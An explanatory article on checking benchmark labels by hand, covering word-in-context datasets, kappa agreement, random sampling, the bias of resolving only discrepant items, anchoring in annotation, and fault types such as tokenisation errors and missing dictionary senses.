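# Checking benchmark labels by hand: small random samples, annotation errors and reported accuracy

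## What does a benchmark label claim, and why check it by hand?

A benchmark is a set of test questions with stored answers that researchers use to score and compare computer systems. In language processing, each question, called an *item*, has an input (say, two sentences) and a *gold label*, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. People supply some gold labels by reading the items, and programs derive others from existing resources. A script compares a system's answers with the gold labels, and the share that match is the system's *reported accuracy*.

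Suppose a benchmark has five items, and for each one a system must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, answering T (true) or F (false). One item is an example from *SemEval-2021 Task 2* (Martelli, Kalach and colleagues, 2021), the pair "the mouse eats the cheese" and "click the right mouse button", for which the right answer is F. A system that answers F here and matches the gold label on three of the other four items has a reported accuracy of 80%. Now suppose the annotator, the person who assigned the labels, had typed T for the mouse pair by mistake. The same five answers would then give a reported accuracy of 60%, and a system that wrongly answered T for that pair would be marked correct.

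A gold label is somebody's claim that an answer is right under the benchmark's rules. An *annotation error* is a gold label that is wrong by those rules, and the *error rate* is the share of a benchmark's items whose gold label is wrong. Such errors are common even in widely used datasets. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites estimates of 6.1% for the test items of CoNLL-2003 (finding names in text), 23.9% for TACRED (extracting relations, such as who works for whom) and up to 30% for GoEmotions (naming the emotion in a text). To find out a given benchmark's error rate, people have to do a *hand check*, which means going back to its items and judging the labels again.

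### One word, two tasks

Labels for word meaning depend on a prior decision about how many meanings a word has. A fixed list of these meanings is called a *sense inventory*. WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English from Princeton University, lists four for the noun *mouse*: the rodent, the computer device, a timid person, and a bruise around the eye. As Miller (1995) explains in *WordNet*, the database groups words into sets of synonyms, and each set stands for one concept. The bruise sense of *mouse* is in a set with *shiner* and *black eye*. About 17% of the words in WordNet at that time had more than one sense.

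*Word sense disambiguation* (WSD) is the task of choosing the correct sense of a word in a sentence from such an inventory. In "click the right mouse button", the correct sense of "mouse" is the device. The *word-in-context task* (WiC) gives the system two sentences that contain the same word, and the system answers T if the word has the same meaning in both and F if it does not. The system does not have to name the meaning, and the task needs no inventory.

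Doing without a sense inventory has advantages. Breit, Revenko and colleagues (2021), in *WiC-TSV*, give the example of a sentence about Apple's chief executive Neil Aspinall, a former road manager of the Beatles. A general inventory has the fruit and the tree, and a technology inventory adds the computer maker, but the company in the sentence is Apple Corps, which the Beatles founded. If neither inventory lists that company, the WSD item has no correct answer. A person could still easily tell whether "Apple" means the same thing there as in a sentence about iPhones.

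The word-in-context task does not specify how fine a difference in meaning counts. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a pair of sentences in which *club* refers once to a social or sporting club and once to a decision-making body. The human label is T because both are organised groups, but a language model that makes a finer distinction answers F. The researchers also tested six older open models without asking them to reason first. Adding a list of candidate senses to the two sentences raised mean accuracy from 74.9% to 81.0% on broad sense distinctions and from 67.7% to 71.9% on fine ones. They caution that the list also gives a model information about the word, so the gain is not all due to a clearer level of detail.

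Whether the two tasks are at bottom the same is a matter of dispute. Hauer and Kondrak (2021), in *WiC = TSV = WSD*, propose that meanings and WordNet senses always line up: where a word means the same thing in two places, one WordNet sense fits both, and where its meaning differs, so does its sense. They call this the sense-meaning hypothesis. If it holds, anyone who can do WSD can also do the word-in-context task: find the sense of the word in each sentence and answer T when the two are identical. In symbols, with $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the sentences and $w$ for the word,

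$$\mathrm{WiC}(C_1, C_2, w) = \text{T} \iff \mathrm{WSD}(C_1, w) = \mathrm{WSD}(C_2, w).$$

Zhou and colleagues reply that tasks which reduce to each other in theory can still differ as tests. When shown the same sense inventory and allowed to reason, their models averaged 92.7% on WSD but 84.9% on the word-in-context task. Much of that gap may arise because a word-in-context answer depends on two readings. If errors are independent, the chance of getting both right is 0.927 squared, or about 0.86. Their objection concerns model performance and does not address whether human gold labels of "same meaning" follow WordNet's senses.

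### Two ways to build the dataset

In *WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) built the original dataset for the task and used a program to label it. They collected example sentences listed under word senses in WordNet, the verb lexicon VerbNet and Wiktionary, and paired sentences that shared a word. The program labelled a pair T if both sentences were listed under the same sense of that word, and F otherwise. WordNet's sense distinctions are very fine (the verb *run* has more than 40 senses), so the researchers removed pairs whose senses were immediate neighbours in WordNet's network or belonged to the same broad category. That left 7,466 pairs.

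Next they measured human accuracy. Four annotators each labelled 100 test items, without a dictionary or any knowledge of WordNet's distinctions, and matched the gold label on 79%, 79%, 80% and 82% of them. Two of the annotators shared 50 items and agreed on 80% of them. On a sample of the pairs removed by pruning, accuracy averaged 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The pruning evidently helped. But it is hard to judge the labels from the 80% figure, because an annotator who disagrees with the gold label may have made a mistake, may divide up the word's meanings differently from WordNet, or may be right.

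Martelli and colleagues instead had annotators choose both the sentences and the labels for MCL-WiC, a dataset in five languages for a 2021 competition. Its English part has 10,000 pairs, of which 8,000 are for training systems. Annotators took half the pairs from United Nations records and half from Wikipedia, and chose only well-formed sentences whose context settled the meaning of the word. Eight annotators worked on the five languages for about six months. For English they consulted several dictionaries, including Merriam-Webster, the Oxford Dictionary of English and Collins. They labelled a pair T if and only if the word had exactly the same meaning, as given by the same dictionary definition, in both sentences. The organisers also asked them to justify their choices with a synonym or a paraphrase.

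To save time, the annotators made two items for each word by pairing one fixed sentence with two others. For *leave*, a sentence about people who "left their homelands" appears once with a choice "left entirely to the parties" and once with a country "leaving no room" for improvement. Both items are labeled F. This shortcut matters to anyone who checks the labels later, because if the annotator had misread the fixed sentence, both labels might have been wrong.

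To measure consistency, Martelli and colleagues drew 500 English pairs at random and compared two annotators' labels. They report a kappa of 0.968.

### What kappa measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. *Kappa* discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

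$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so their observed agreement, $A_o$, is 0.70. One annotator uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, so by chance they would both choose "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Expected agreement, $A_e$, is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. This means that annotators who agree on 70% of items have achieved only about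 a third of the possible improvement over chance. The effect is stronger when one label is much more common. If 95% of utterances are statements, two annotators labelling at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of them, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

MCL-WiC has equal numbers of T and F labels. If the two annotators also used each label half the time, a kappa of 0.968 means they agreed on 98.4% of the items, or disagreed on 8 in 500. Under the same assumption, the 80% agreement in the original WiC corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

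Hauer and Kondrak take this contrast as evidence that sense inventories are crucial to reliable annotation. The dictionaries probably helped, but the MCL-WiC annotators also had detailed guidelines and sentences that colleagues had chosen for clarity, either of which would also raise agreement. A related experiment suggests that a definition alone does not ensure high agreement. Breit and colleagues gave two native speakers a sentence, a definition of one sense and a broader term for it, and asked whether the word had that sense in the sentence. The two agreed on 42 of 50 shared items, or 84%. They saw only one sense at a time, so the comparison is loose, but their agreement was much closer to that of the original WiC than to that of MCL-WiC.

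### Why agreement is not correctness

Agreement shows that annotators apply a procedure consistently, but not that the procedure leads to the right answer or that they carried it out properly. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. In word-meaning annotation, both annotators can be wrong without any prejudice, for instance when they know the common sense of a word and neither thinks of the rare one.

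Guidelines can have the same effect. In the agreement test for MCL-WiC, the second group of annotators received the same guidelines as the first. If those guidelines led people to treat a distinction as too small to matter, both groups would ignore it, and kappa would stay high even where a dictionary gives two definitions. The input can also contain errors. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found wrong part-of-speech tags and badly formed examples in the dictionaries they used, and repaired or removed those they found. If such an error survives, every annotator sees the same defective item and may well give the same answer.

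Low agreement does not prove that labels are bad, since some questions have no single right answer. Klie and colleagues conclude that reliable annotation is necessary but not sufficient for good labels, and they strongly recommend that dataset makers inspect part of the finished dataset and estimate its error rate. Outsiders would find it harder to do this for MCL-WiC. Hauer and Kondrak point out that its published procedure does not fully specify what annotators did when dictionaries disagreed, and that not everyone has access to the same dictionaries, so the labels "cannot be readily verified".

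### Why people check a random sample

Checking every label would be the most reliable method, but it is rarely practical. The English training set of MCL-WiC has 8,000 sentence pairs for 4,000 words. With three sentences per word, a full check would mean looking up 12,000 occurrences and weighing the dictionary entries for each. Hauer and Kondrak checked only 60 randomly selected items from that set because, they explain, such items are difficult and slow to analyse, particularly with more than one annotator.

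When every item in a dataset is equally likely to be sampled, the share of wrong labels in the sample estimates the error rate of the whole dataset, within a margin (expressed as a confidence interval) that shrinks as the sample grows. Programs that flag suspicious labels find more errors per hour of work, but Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that a sample chosen this way can give a biased rate, and they still consider random sampling the best tool for estimating quality. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show how large that bias could be. They took 140 items, from a new dataset modelled on the original WiC, on which a language model had disagreed with the gold label, and their annotators judged the model correct on 76. That 54% applies only to disputed items, so it can't be used as the error rate of the whole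 dataset.

A random check can be used to estimate an error rate or to test a hypothesis against the labels. To estimate an error rate, the checker compares each sampled label with the benchmark's own rules and counts the failures. Hauer and Kondrak wanted to test the hypothesis that the WordNet senses of a word in two sentences predict the gold label. If *mouse* has different senses in the two sentences, for example, the label should be F. The checker works out the prediction without looking at the gold label, compares the two, and then considers whether each mismatch is a failure of the hypothesis or has another cause. The original WiC cannot be used for this test because its labels follow from the sense under which a dictionary lists each example, so it cannot contain an exception. The MCL-WiC annotators worked from other dictionaries, so any of their labels could have contradicted WordNet.

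Checking the hypothesis does not automatically yield an error rate, because the checker looks closely at the mismatches and skips the items where prediction and label agree, and some of those labels may be wrong too. For example, if WordNet does not separate two meanings that the Oxford dictionary separates, and the annotator misses the difference, the prediction and the gold label are both T and the error goes unnoticed.

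## How is a small hand check carried out?

Under Hauer and Kondrak's hypothesis, a word keeps its meaning from one sentence to another exactly when its WordNet sense stays the same, so a checker looks for two kinds of item that would contradict it. The first is an item labelled T (same meaning) in which the word has two different WordNet senses, which would suggest that WordNet divides the word too finely. The second is an item labelled F (different meanings) in which the word has the same sense both times, which would suggest that WordNet's division is too coarse. Hauer and Kondrak write that natural language is not pure logic, so refuting the hypothesis would take exceptions in a substantial fraction of items, leaving aside errors and gaps in the dictionaries. They do not say how large that fraction would have to be.

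### The 60-item check

The check went as follows:

1. They drew 60 items at random from the English training set of MCL-WiC.
2. Without looking at the gold label, they chose a WordNet sense for the word in each of the two sentences.
3. They derived an answer from the two senses: T if they were the same, F if they were different.
4. They compared this answer with the gold label.
5. Wherever the two differed, they studied the item to find out why.

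For example, one item pairs a sentence about people who "left their homelands" with one about a choice "left entirely to the parties", though this item may not have been among the 60. WordNet has one sense of *leave* for going away from a place and another for entrusting something to someone. A checker who picks those two senses derives the answer F, which matches the gold label, so the item conforms to the hypothesis and needs no further study.

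Step 2 takes most of the time. For each choice, Hauer and Kondrak used the definition and usage examples of every available sense, the other words in its synonym set, and the more general set above it. The more general set helps when definitions are short. For example, WordNet places one sense of *mouse* under rodents and another under electronic devices.

They found that 55 of the 60 items (91.7%) "unquestionably conform" to the hypothesis. They attributed two of the other five to word-splitting errors in the dataset, two to senses missing from WordNet and one to a possible error by an MCL-WiC annotator, so they counted none as a genuine exception. The 91.7% is a success rate for the hypothesis. Since only one of the five mismatches may be an annotator's error, the other 8.3% is not an error rate for the gold labels.

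### Twenty errors chosen on purpose

Before this, Hauer and Kondrak had tried the same test with a program choosing the senses. They ran ESCHER, a word sense disambiguation system that had scored about 80% on standard tests, on the 1,000 items of the English development set. It failed to produce both senses for 25 items, and on the other 975, the answers derived from its senses matched the gold label 78.5% of the time.

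That is about what they expected if the hypothesis is true. ESCHER should get both senses right in roughly 0.801 squared, or 64%, of items. Wrong senses can also lead to the right answer by luck, especially when the gold label is F, because any two different senses then give that answer. Allowing for this, and assuming errors are independent, they calculated an expected accuracy of 77.8%.

The experiment still left about 210 mismatches, many of which have no bearing on the hypothesis because the program so often picks the wrong sense. Hauer and Kondrak therefore examined 20 of them by hand, ten where ESCHER's senses gave T and the gold label was F, and ten the other way round. The sample was not random. They wanted the items most likely to be real exceptions, so they took only those on which a second system, LIORI, had given the same answer as the gold label. They reasoned that this would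 filter out some wrong labels. However, LIORI was trained on MCL-WiC's own labels and may reproduce the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, which makes the filter weaker than it looks.

In 13 of the 20 items, ESCHER had chosen a wrong sense. In three, WordNet lacked the needed sense. Hauer and Kondrak attributed three more to wrong gold labels and left one unresolved because they could not decide which sense *richly* has in "richly rewarding".

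In their summary, Hauer and Kondrak combine the two exercises and refer to 25 apparent exceptions across 80 items. They do not give this as a percentage, and it should not be read as one. They selected the 20 items in the first exercise for being mismatches, so the total depends on how many they chose to examine. If they had examined 100 of ESCHER's errors instead of 20, the total would have been 105 in 160, or 66% rather than 31%, with no change in the dataset or the hypothesis. More than half of the 25 are also just mistakes by a program. Only the 5 in 60 can be generalized, and only to the English training data.

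### Choices in the design

Even a check this small involves several decisions that affect the result, including how to draw the sample. The MCL-WiC file appears to keep the two items for each word together (those for *leave* are numbers 624 and 625), so the first 60 items would cover only 30 words. A random draw of 60 from the 8,000 items has about a one in five chance of including both items for at least one word. Randomly drawing 60 words and then one item for each would prevent this and still give every item the same chance of selection.

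A simple random sample also covers common kinds of item much better than rare ones. Martelli and colleagues report that the training set has 4,124 items for nouns, 2,270 for verbs, 1,430 for adjectives and 176 for adverbs. A typical sample of 60 would include about 31 nouns, 17 verbs, 11 adjectives and one adverb, so someone interested in adverbs would have to sample them separately. Fixing the sample size in advance is also wise, because a checker who can stop at any time may stop when the results look good.

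Whoever designs the check must also decide what to hide from the checker. Hauer and Kondrak hid the gold labels during step 2. WordNet's senses are so fine that a checker will often hesitate between two of them, and a checker who knows the label has a reason to choose the senses that fit it, two different ones if the label is F or a single one if it is T.

Hiding the label does not make the two sense choices independent of each other, and the hypothesis is about senses that annotators can assign independently. A checker who reads both sentences together will usually have a view on whether the word means the same thing before opening WordNet. If that view guides the choice of senses, the derived answer is in effect a direct judgement of sameness, and it could match the gold label even if WordNet's senses did not correspond to meanings. A stricter design would split the 60 pairs into 120 single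 sentences, shuffle them, and have the checker assign a sense to each without seeing its partner. ESCHER worked on one sentence at a time in the earlier experiment, but Hauer and Kondrak do not report doing the same by hand.

Hauer and Kondrak judged the items themselves, so the people who proposed the hypothesis also decided which senses the words had and what had caused each mismatch. They mention the effort needed to avoid unconscious bias, but the only precaution they describe is hiding the labels. They do not say how many people judged each item or how often they agreed. Hauer reprints the check in his doctoral thesis, *Toward a Concept-Based Theory of Lexical Semantics* (2023), and says that "we were unable to reach a consensus" on *richly*. At least two people therefore discussed that item, though it belongs to the earlier set of 20. If two checkers had each chosen all 120 senses independently,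 a kappa for their choices would have shown how far the 91.7% depends on who did the checking.

The checker also needs a rule for items that do not fit the procedure. In four of the five mismatches, Hauer and Kondrak judged that WordNet had no proper sense for one of the words, so strictly speaking the hypothesis made no prediction. They kept these items in the total but did not count them as successes, which is the cautious choice. Medical statisticians face the same problem with test results that are neither positive nor negative. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on diagnostic studies warns against discarding such results and suggests calculating the figures twice, counting the unclear results as positive and then as negative. Here that would give a success rate between 55 and 59 out of 60, or 91.7% to 98.3%. It is best to choose the rule before seeing any mismatches, because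 afterwards the checker knows which choice makes the result look better.

Finally, Hauer and Kondrak published their annotations for all 60 items, so a sceptical reader can examine and dispute each sense choice, including those for the 55 items that matched. This is probably the most useful safeguard when authors do the judging themselves, and it takes almost no work for a sample this small.

### Errors among the matches

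Those 55 are worth rechecking, because Hauer and Kondrak studied only the mismatches further. Medical researchers have long used the same shortcut, which they call discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and then retest only the patients whose two results differ.

The FDA works through an example with 220 patients. An older test and a newer one agree on 211 of them (95.9%) and disagree on nine. A perfectly accurate third test shows that the older test was wrong on eight of the nine. If researchers correct those eight results, agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But in the example, both tests were also wrong on seven of the 211 patients whom nobody retested, so retesting only the disagreements found eight of the older test's 15 errors.

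The rise to 99.5% is also misleading because nobody retests the agreements, so retesting can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even tossing a coin to settle the nine cases would raise the apparent agreement.

This closely parallels the hand check, with the answer derived from WordNet corresponding to the new test and the gold label to the older one. Hauer and Kondrak do not adjust their 91.7% upwards, but their conclusion that the 80 items contain no clear evidence against the hypothesis rests on a process that could only shift the results in the hypothesis's favour. A mismatch could be attributed to an error in the dataset or a gap in WordNet, while a match could never be reclassified as an exception.

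The remedy in the FDA's guidance is to apply the accurate test to at least some of the cases that agree. In a sample of 60, a second checker could look up 20 of the 55 matches in the dictionaries that the MCL-WiC annotators used. Mixing these with the five mismatches would keep the second checker from knowing which were which.

### Blind annotation or approval?

A faster alternative to annotating from scratch is to show people each gold label and ask whether it is right. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2022), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, did this for entity linking, which means finding names in a text and connecting each one to the right Wikipedia page. On eight datasets, they checked the gold labels and the links produced by two systems, E2E and REL. Crowd workers saw the links from one of these three sources at a time and could verify a link, replace it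 with a better one, or remove it. Only one worker judged each document's links from a given source, and the researchers accepted work only from people who passed a control task. They collected 167,432 judgements for $6,520.

The workers approved most of what they saw. In an earlier version of the study, Ding and colleagues (2021) reported that the workers verified around 90% of the gold labels for many of the datasets and 96.4% for the best, ACE2004. The counts in their table imply rates above 99%, a discrepancy they do not explain. More surprisingly, the workers verified E2E's links consistently more often than the gold links.

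Ding and colleagues conclude that the usual scoring method, which requires an exact match with the gold label, is too strict. That may well be right, but the workers may also have been too lenient. The earlier version of the study discusses the default effect, people's tendency to accept whatever option they are given, and notes that rejecting a label is a more deliberate act than writing one. No group of workers linked the same names from scratch, so the results don't show how much of the approval was due to the quality of the links and how much to the workers' readiness to approve them.

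Asking workers to approve existing links also fails to reveal missing ones, which workers in this study could not add. ACE2004 had the highest verification rate of any gold standard, but it lacked nearly 65% of the links that workers verified in the three sources combined. Missing labels are less of a concern for MCL-WiC, where every item has exactly one label.

A direct test of leniency compares people who start from scratch with people who start from a suggestion, using the same material. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran such an experiment in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. *Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgement to drift towards a value the person has already seen. The task was to mark the grammar of 360 sentences by learners of English, including which other word each word depends on and how.

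Five trained students took part, with roles assigned at random for each sentence. One annotated the sentence from scratch, and a second reviewed that annotation. A third and a fourth corrected the output of two programs, Turbo and RBG respectively. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced what they were correcting. This gave three gold standards for the same sentences, and the researchers scored both programs against each one. The scores below are the percentage of words for which a program gave the right connection and the right type of connection.

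| How people made the gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotating from scratch, then reviewing | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Correcting Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Correcting RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The programs score almost the same against the annotation made from scratch, but each wins clearly when the gold standard is a corrected version of its own output. Turbo's score of 89.2 against its own corrected output means that the reviewers changed about 11 words in 100, whereas the annotation made from scratch differs from Turbo's output on about 18 in 100.

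Some of that difference may not be error, since a sentence can have more than one acceptable analysis. To check this, the fifth student compared the versions wherever they disagreed, without knowing their source. Students in this role preferred the version from scratch to the corrected Turbo output in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the type of label. The preference rose to between 79% and 85% when a reviewer had approved a label that only Turbo proposed, and fell to between 52% and 58% when both programs had proposed the same label. So reviewers had approved many real errors, mostly ones that only one program had made.

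Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the students had trained for two months, had each annotated about 800 sentences, and had to delete a mark beside every word to approve it. Anchoring can also inflate agreement. In a 1993 experiment that Berzak and colleagues cite, annotators who tagged parts of speech from scratch agreed on 92.8% of words, while those who corrected a program's tags agreed on 96.5%. The 1993 researchers concluded that correction was faster and gave better annotations. Berzak and colleagues added a round of review to the work done from scratch, which removed many slips, and reached the opposite conclusion.

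*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowd workers anchored on a language model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous task, and leaves open whether experts would resist this better. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators judged the emotions in 40 short texts with a model's labels in view, and agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without the labels, agreement fell only slightly, which suggests little anchoring. The work also took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. But with so few texts and no definitions of the emotions, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

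Anchoring makes the estimated error rate too low, because a checker who sees the gold labels will approve some wrong ones. Saving a third of the time may justify that risk when there are thousands of texts to label, but hardly when there are 60 items to check.

A checker can also label the items blind and see the existing labels afterwards, as Hauer and Kondrak did. In *WhoSaidIt*, a 2026 project on labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators likewise see a language model's suggestions only after recording their own labels. Seeing the suggestions afterwards is still useful because people working alone overlook things. On the texts where people and model had disagreed, the annotators' original labels were rarely wrong, but they had often left labels out, and for several kinds of label they had found only about half the cases. For example, they had missed the label "vegetarian",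 which the model had caught, on an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

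## What kinds of fault does a hand check find?

Hauer and Kondrak trace their five mismatches to three kinds of fault: badly divided text (two items), meanings missing from WordNet (two) and a probable annotation error (one). Audits of larger benchmarks find the same faults in different proportions. Distinguishing them is useful because they have different causes and need different repairs, and because badly divided text or a missing meaning can affect an item whose gold label is correct.

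### Text cut into the wrong units

Labelling a word requires knowing where it begins and ends. A program usually finds these boundaries by *tokenisation*, splitting the text into words and punctuation marks (tokens). Other programs then work out each word's part of speech and dictionary form. Spaces usually show where English words end, but some units of meaning contain a space. If a program or an annotator takes only half of such a unit, the label goes to a fragment with no separate meaning.

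One of the two items concerns *together* in "the final coming together". MCL-WiC labels it an adverb, which it would be in "they ate together". Hauer and Kondrak point out that here it is the particle of a phrasal verb, *come together*, just as *up* is part of *give up*. The other item concerns *shiner* in "shoes shiners met the inspector". MCL-WiC treats *shiner* as an independent noun, whose WordNet senses include a black eye, but here it is part of a compound for people who polish shoes.

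These faults spoil an item but don't necessarily make its label wrong. For example, if the other sentence in the pair were about a black eye, F would be the right answer however one divided "shoes shiners". Hauer and Kondrak do not print the other sentences, and say only that the faults interfere with the annotation and prevent a proper choice of WordNet sense.

More is known about how such faults arise in CoNLL-2003, a set of Reuters news articles in which annotators marked the names of people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous other things. Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, examined 3,182 of its 35,089 labels by hand, having picked those that several name-finding systems disputed. They judged 850 of them wrong and came across another 470 errors nearby. The total of 1,320 is 3.8% of all the labels. They sorted the errors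 into six classes:

| Class | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | Right words, wrong type of name | The city of Antwerp labelled as an organisation |
| Span | Right type, wrong boundaries | The skier Ingeborg Helen Markein marked without her surname |
| Both | Wrong type and wrong boundaries | Only "Arab" marked, as miscellaneous, in the name of the football club Arab Contractors |
| Wrong | Not a name at all | "Wednesday" labelled as an organisation |
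| Sentence | False sentence break | "Berlin Grand Prix" split after "Berlin" |
| Token | False word boundary | "trip-Canada" treated as one word |

Only the Token and Sentence classes resemble *together* and *shiner*. A program had left "trip-Canada" as a single token, so the annotator could give it only one label and chose "miscellaneous". No label would have been right, because only part of the token is a name. Another program had ended a sentence after "Berlin" in "Berlin Grand Prix". The dataset's format does not allow a name to span two sentences, so the race became two names, and scoring counts a mistake of this kind twice.

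Reiss and colleagues found 421 wrong labels among 5,648 in the test set, or 7.5%. Excluding the Token and Sentence classes leaves 348, or 6.2%, so about one error in six comes from splitting the text incorrectly into tokens or sentences. Klie and colleagues cite 6.1% for the same test items, which is close to the lower figure and probably excludes these splitting errors. In the training set, false sentence breaks alone account for 26% of the errors.

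Text processing causes these errors, and the repair is to split the text again and then label the new pieces. Reiss and colleagues split "trip-Canada" into a word, a hyphen and a name, and labelled the name as a location. Unlike relabelling, this repair changes the tokens, so the answers that systems had given in the original 2003 competition no longer lined up with the text. The researchers had to copy the label of each divided token onto its pieces before they could score the answers again.

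The standard English test sets for WSD have similar faults. For *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022) asked an experienced linguist to check 5,523 items from these sets. The linguist found a wrongly divided word or a wrong dictionary form in 2.9% of them, and a wrong part of speech in another 0.3%. In one item about "the United Kingdom", only *kingdom* was marked for labelling, and its gold label gave two senses for a country with a monarch. WordNet has an entry for *United Kingdom*, so the repair was to join the two words and assign that sense. In another item, the noun *defeat* in "immune to defeat" was labelled with a sense of the verb.

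### Answers missing from the list

Even when the text is divided correctly, the right answer may not be among the options. One of the 60 items uses the verb *breach* for an animal, such as a whale, breaking the surface of the water. Another uses *spotter* for the member of a motor racing team who talks to the driver by radio. Hauer and Kondrak found the first meaning in Merriam-Webster and the second in the Oxford English Dictionary, but neither is in WordNet. They judged that none of WordNet's senses for these words is broad enough to include the missing meanings.

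A missing sense like this can make two different meanings look the same. Suppose one sentence is about a whale breaching and the other about soldiers breaching a wall. If the checker's list has no sense for the whale, the checker may use the wall sense for both, and the derived answer is then T. An annotator using Merriam-Webster sees two definitions and answers F. The paper does not give the gold labels for *breach* and *spotter*, but Hauer and Kondrak had earlier examined 20 ESCHER errors, and three of them involved missing senses. In all three, the gold label was F and ESCHER's senses gave T. The words were *partake* in the sense of joining in an activity ("partaken in many management courses"), *instant* for something quick to prepare, and *familiar* for something relating to a family.

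In cases like these, the gold label is probably right. MCL-WiC's annotators did not use WordNet, and people taking the test do not need it, so a gap in WordNet affects only the checker. Such a gap becomes a fault of the benchmark when the gold labels are themselves WordNet senses, as in word sense disambiguation (WSD).

Maru and colleagues' linguist found that 6.8% of the items in the standard WSD test sets had a wrong label and no suitable sense in WordNet to replace it. In a separate test set of texts from one specialised field, this was true of 17.1% of 1,251 items. For example, in the sentence "Mangroves provide nurseries for 85 per cent of commercial fish species", the gold label for *nurseries* was a building with glass walls and a roof for growing plants, but none of the other senses was right either.

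*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent review of the test set that Maru and colleagues had corrected. Three professional lexicographers independently checked 363 items on which language models' answers differed from the label. For each item, they either chose a WordNet sense or said that they could not answer and gave a reason. At least one lexicographer marked 57 items as having no applicable sense, 34 as having an inadequate sense inventory, and 8 as having defective input. Some items received more than one of these reasons, so the flags cover 77 different items. Philippov, Salman and colleagues used the review to build lexEN, a further corrected version of the test set.

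*Mute* is an example of "no sense applies". The sentence's writer suggests it would help if political leaders were mute instead of "eloquently 'concerned'". The sense offered was "unable to speak because of hereditary deafness". All three reviewers rejected it, and two explained that the word here means choosing to be silent. WordNet therefore lacks this everyday meaning, as well as the ones about whales and racing cars.

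For *even*, the problem was an inadequate sense inventory. The sentence describes New York trying to get out of a commitment "even as Chicago and other cities are moving to institute it", but the sense offered was "in spite of; notwithstanding". All three reviewers declined to answer. Two explained that *even as* means "at the very same time as", and the third noted that it is a fixed phrase.

The *even as* case is close to the tokenisation faults, because the annotator again has to label one part of a larger unit, but it needs a different repair. Joining the two words works for *United Kingdom* because WordNet lists it. WordNet does not list *even as*, so the joined unit would have no senses until the phrase was added to the inventory.

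The eight items with defective input contain errors in the text itself. In one, Nicolas Sarkozy wishes to look for "missing points of growth 'with the teeth'". One reviewer called this a very non-literal translation and explained that the translator had added *points*, which has no counterpart in the original French. No inventory could contain a suitable meaning for the word, and dividing the sentence differently would not help. The only options are to correct the translation or drop the item.

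Whether a sense is missing is partly a matter of opinion. Of the 77 items, 50 were flagged by only one reviewer, 22 by two, and 5 by all three. Philippov and colleagues also report that one reviewer was more willing than the others to say that no sense applied. Two reviewers said that no sense applied to *cost* in "It won't cost you a cent", although WordNet has a sense defined as "require to lose, suffer, or sacrifice". A more lenient reviewer could accept that sense as close enough. Identifying missing senses for *breach* and *spotter* also required a judgement that no existing sense was close enough.

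The natural repair is to add the missing senses to the list. Hauer and Kondrak recommend WordNet partly because it is free to modify. But adding a sense to an existing benchmark changes the options for every item that contains the word, so old labels and scores may need revisiting. Philippov and colleagues took the simpler course of removing the 27 items that at least two reviewers had declined. Maru and colleagues' corrected test set has 4,917 items, 606 fewer than the linguist reviewed, and the roughly 375 with no suitable sense are presumably among those removed. Removal makes the scores fairer, but it also makes the test easier than real text, where people use *mute* in ways that WordNet does not list. Another possibility is to let systems answer that no sense fits, as the reviewers could.

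Question-answering benchmarks have a related problem. They list the answers that the scoring program accepts, but a system can give answers that aren't on the list. The program marks these wrong even when they are correct. For instance, if two people held a post in the same year and the benchmark lists only one of them, a system that names the other is marked wrong.

*Let the Agent Search* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about dated events by searching a database. On the simple questions in one benchmark, Timeline-CronQuestion, official scoring counted 406 of the system's answers as errors. Of these, 371 (91.4%) were factually correct answers that the single gold answer left out. The system's builders made this count, and it covers only answers marked wrong. Even so, it is far too large to be explained by generous judging of a few borderline cases.

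Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, extended and corrected the answers in a benchmark where each answer is a set of Wikipedia pages. A typical question asks for comedy films about martial arts from China. A program had generated the questions and answers from Wikipedia's category names, so a film that fits the description but lacks the category could easily be left out. While studying a language model's errors, the researchers noticed that some of its "wrong" answers appeared to be correct but missing from the gold set. They also found gold answers that the Wikipedia page did not fully support. They then reviewed the answers to all 100 test questions and 10 development questions by hand and published a revised set. This was feasible because the version they used has only 328 candidate pages.

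### Labels that are wrong or open to dispute

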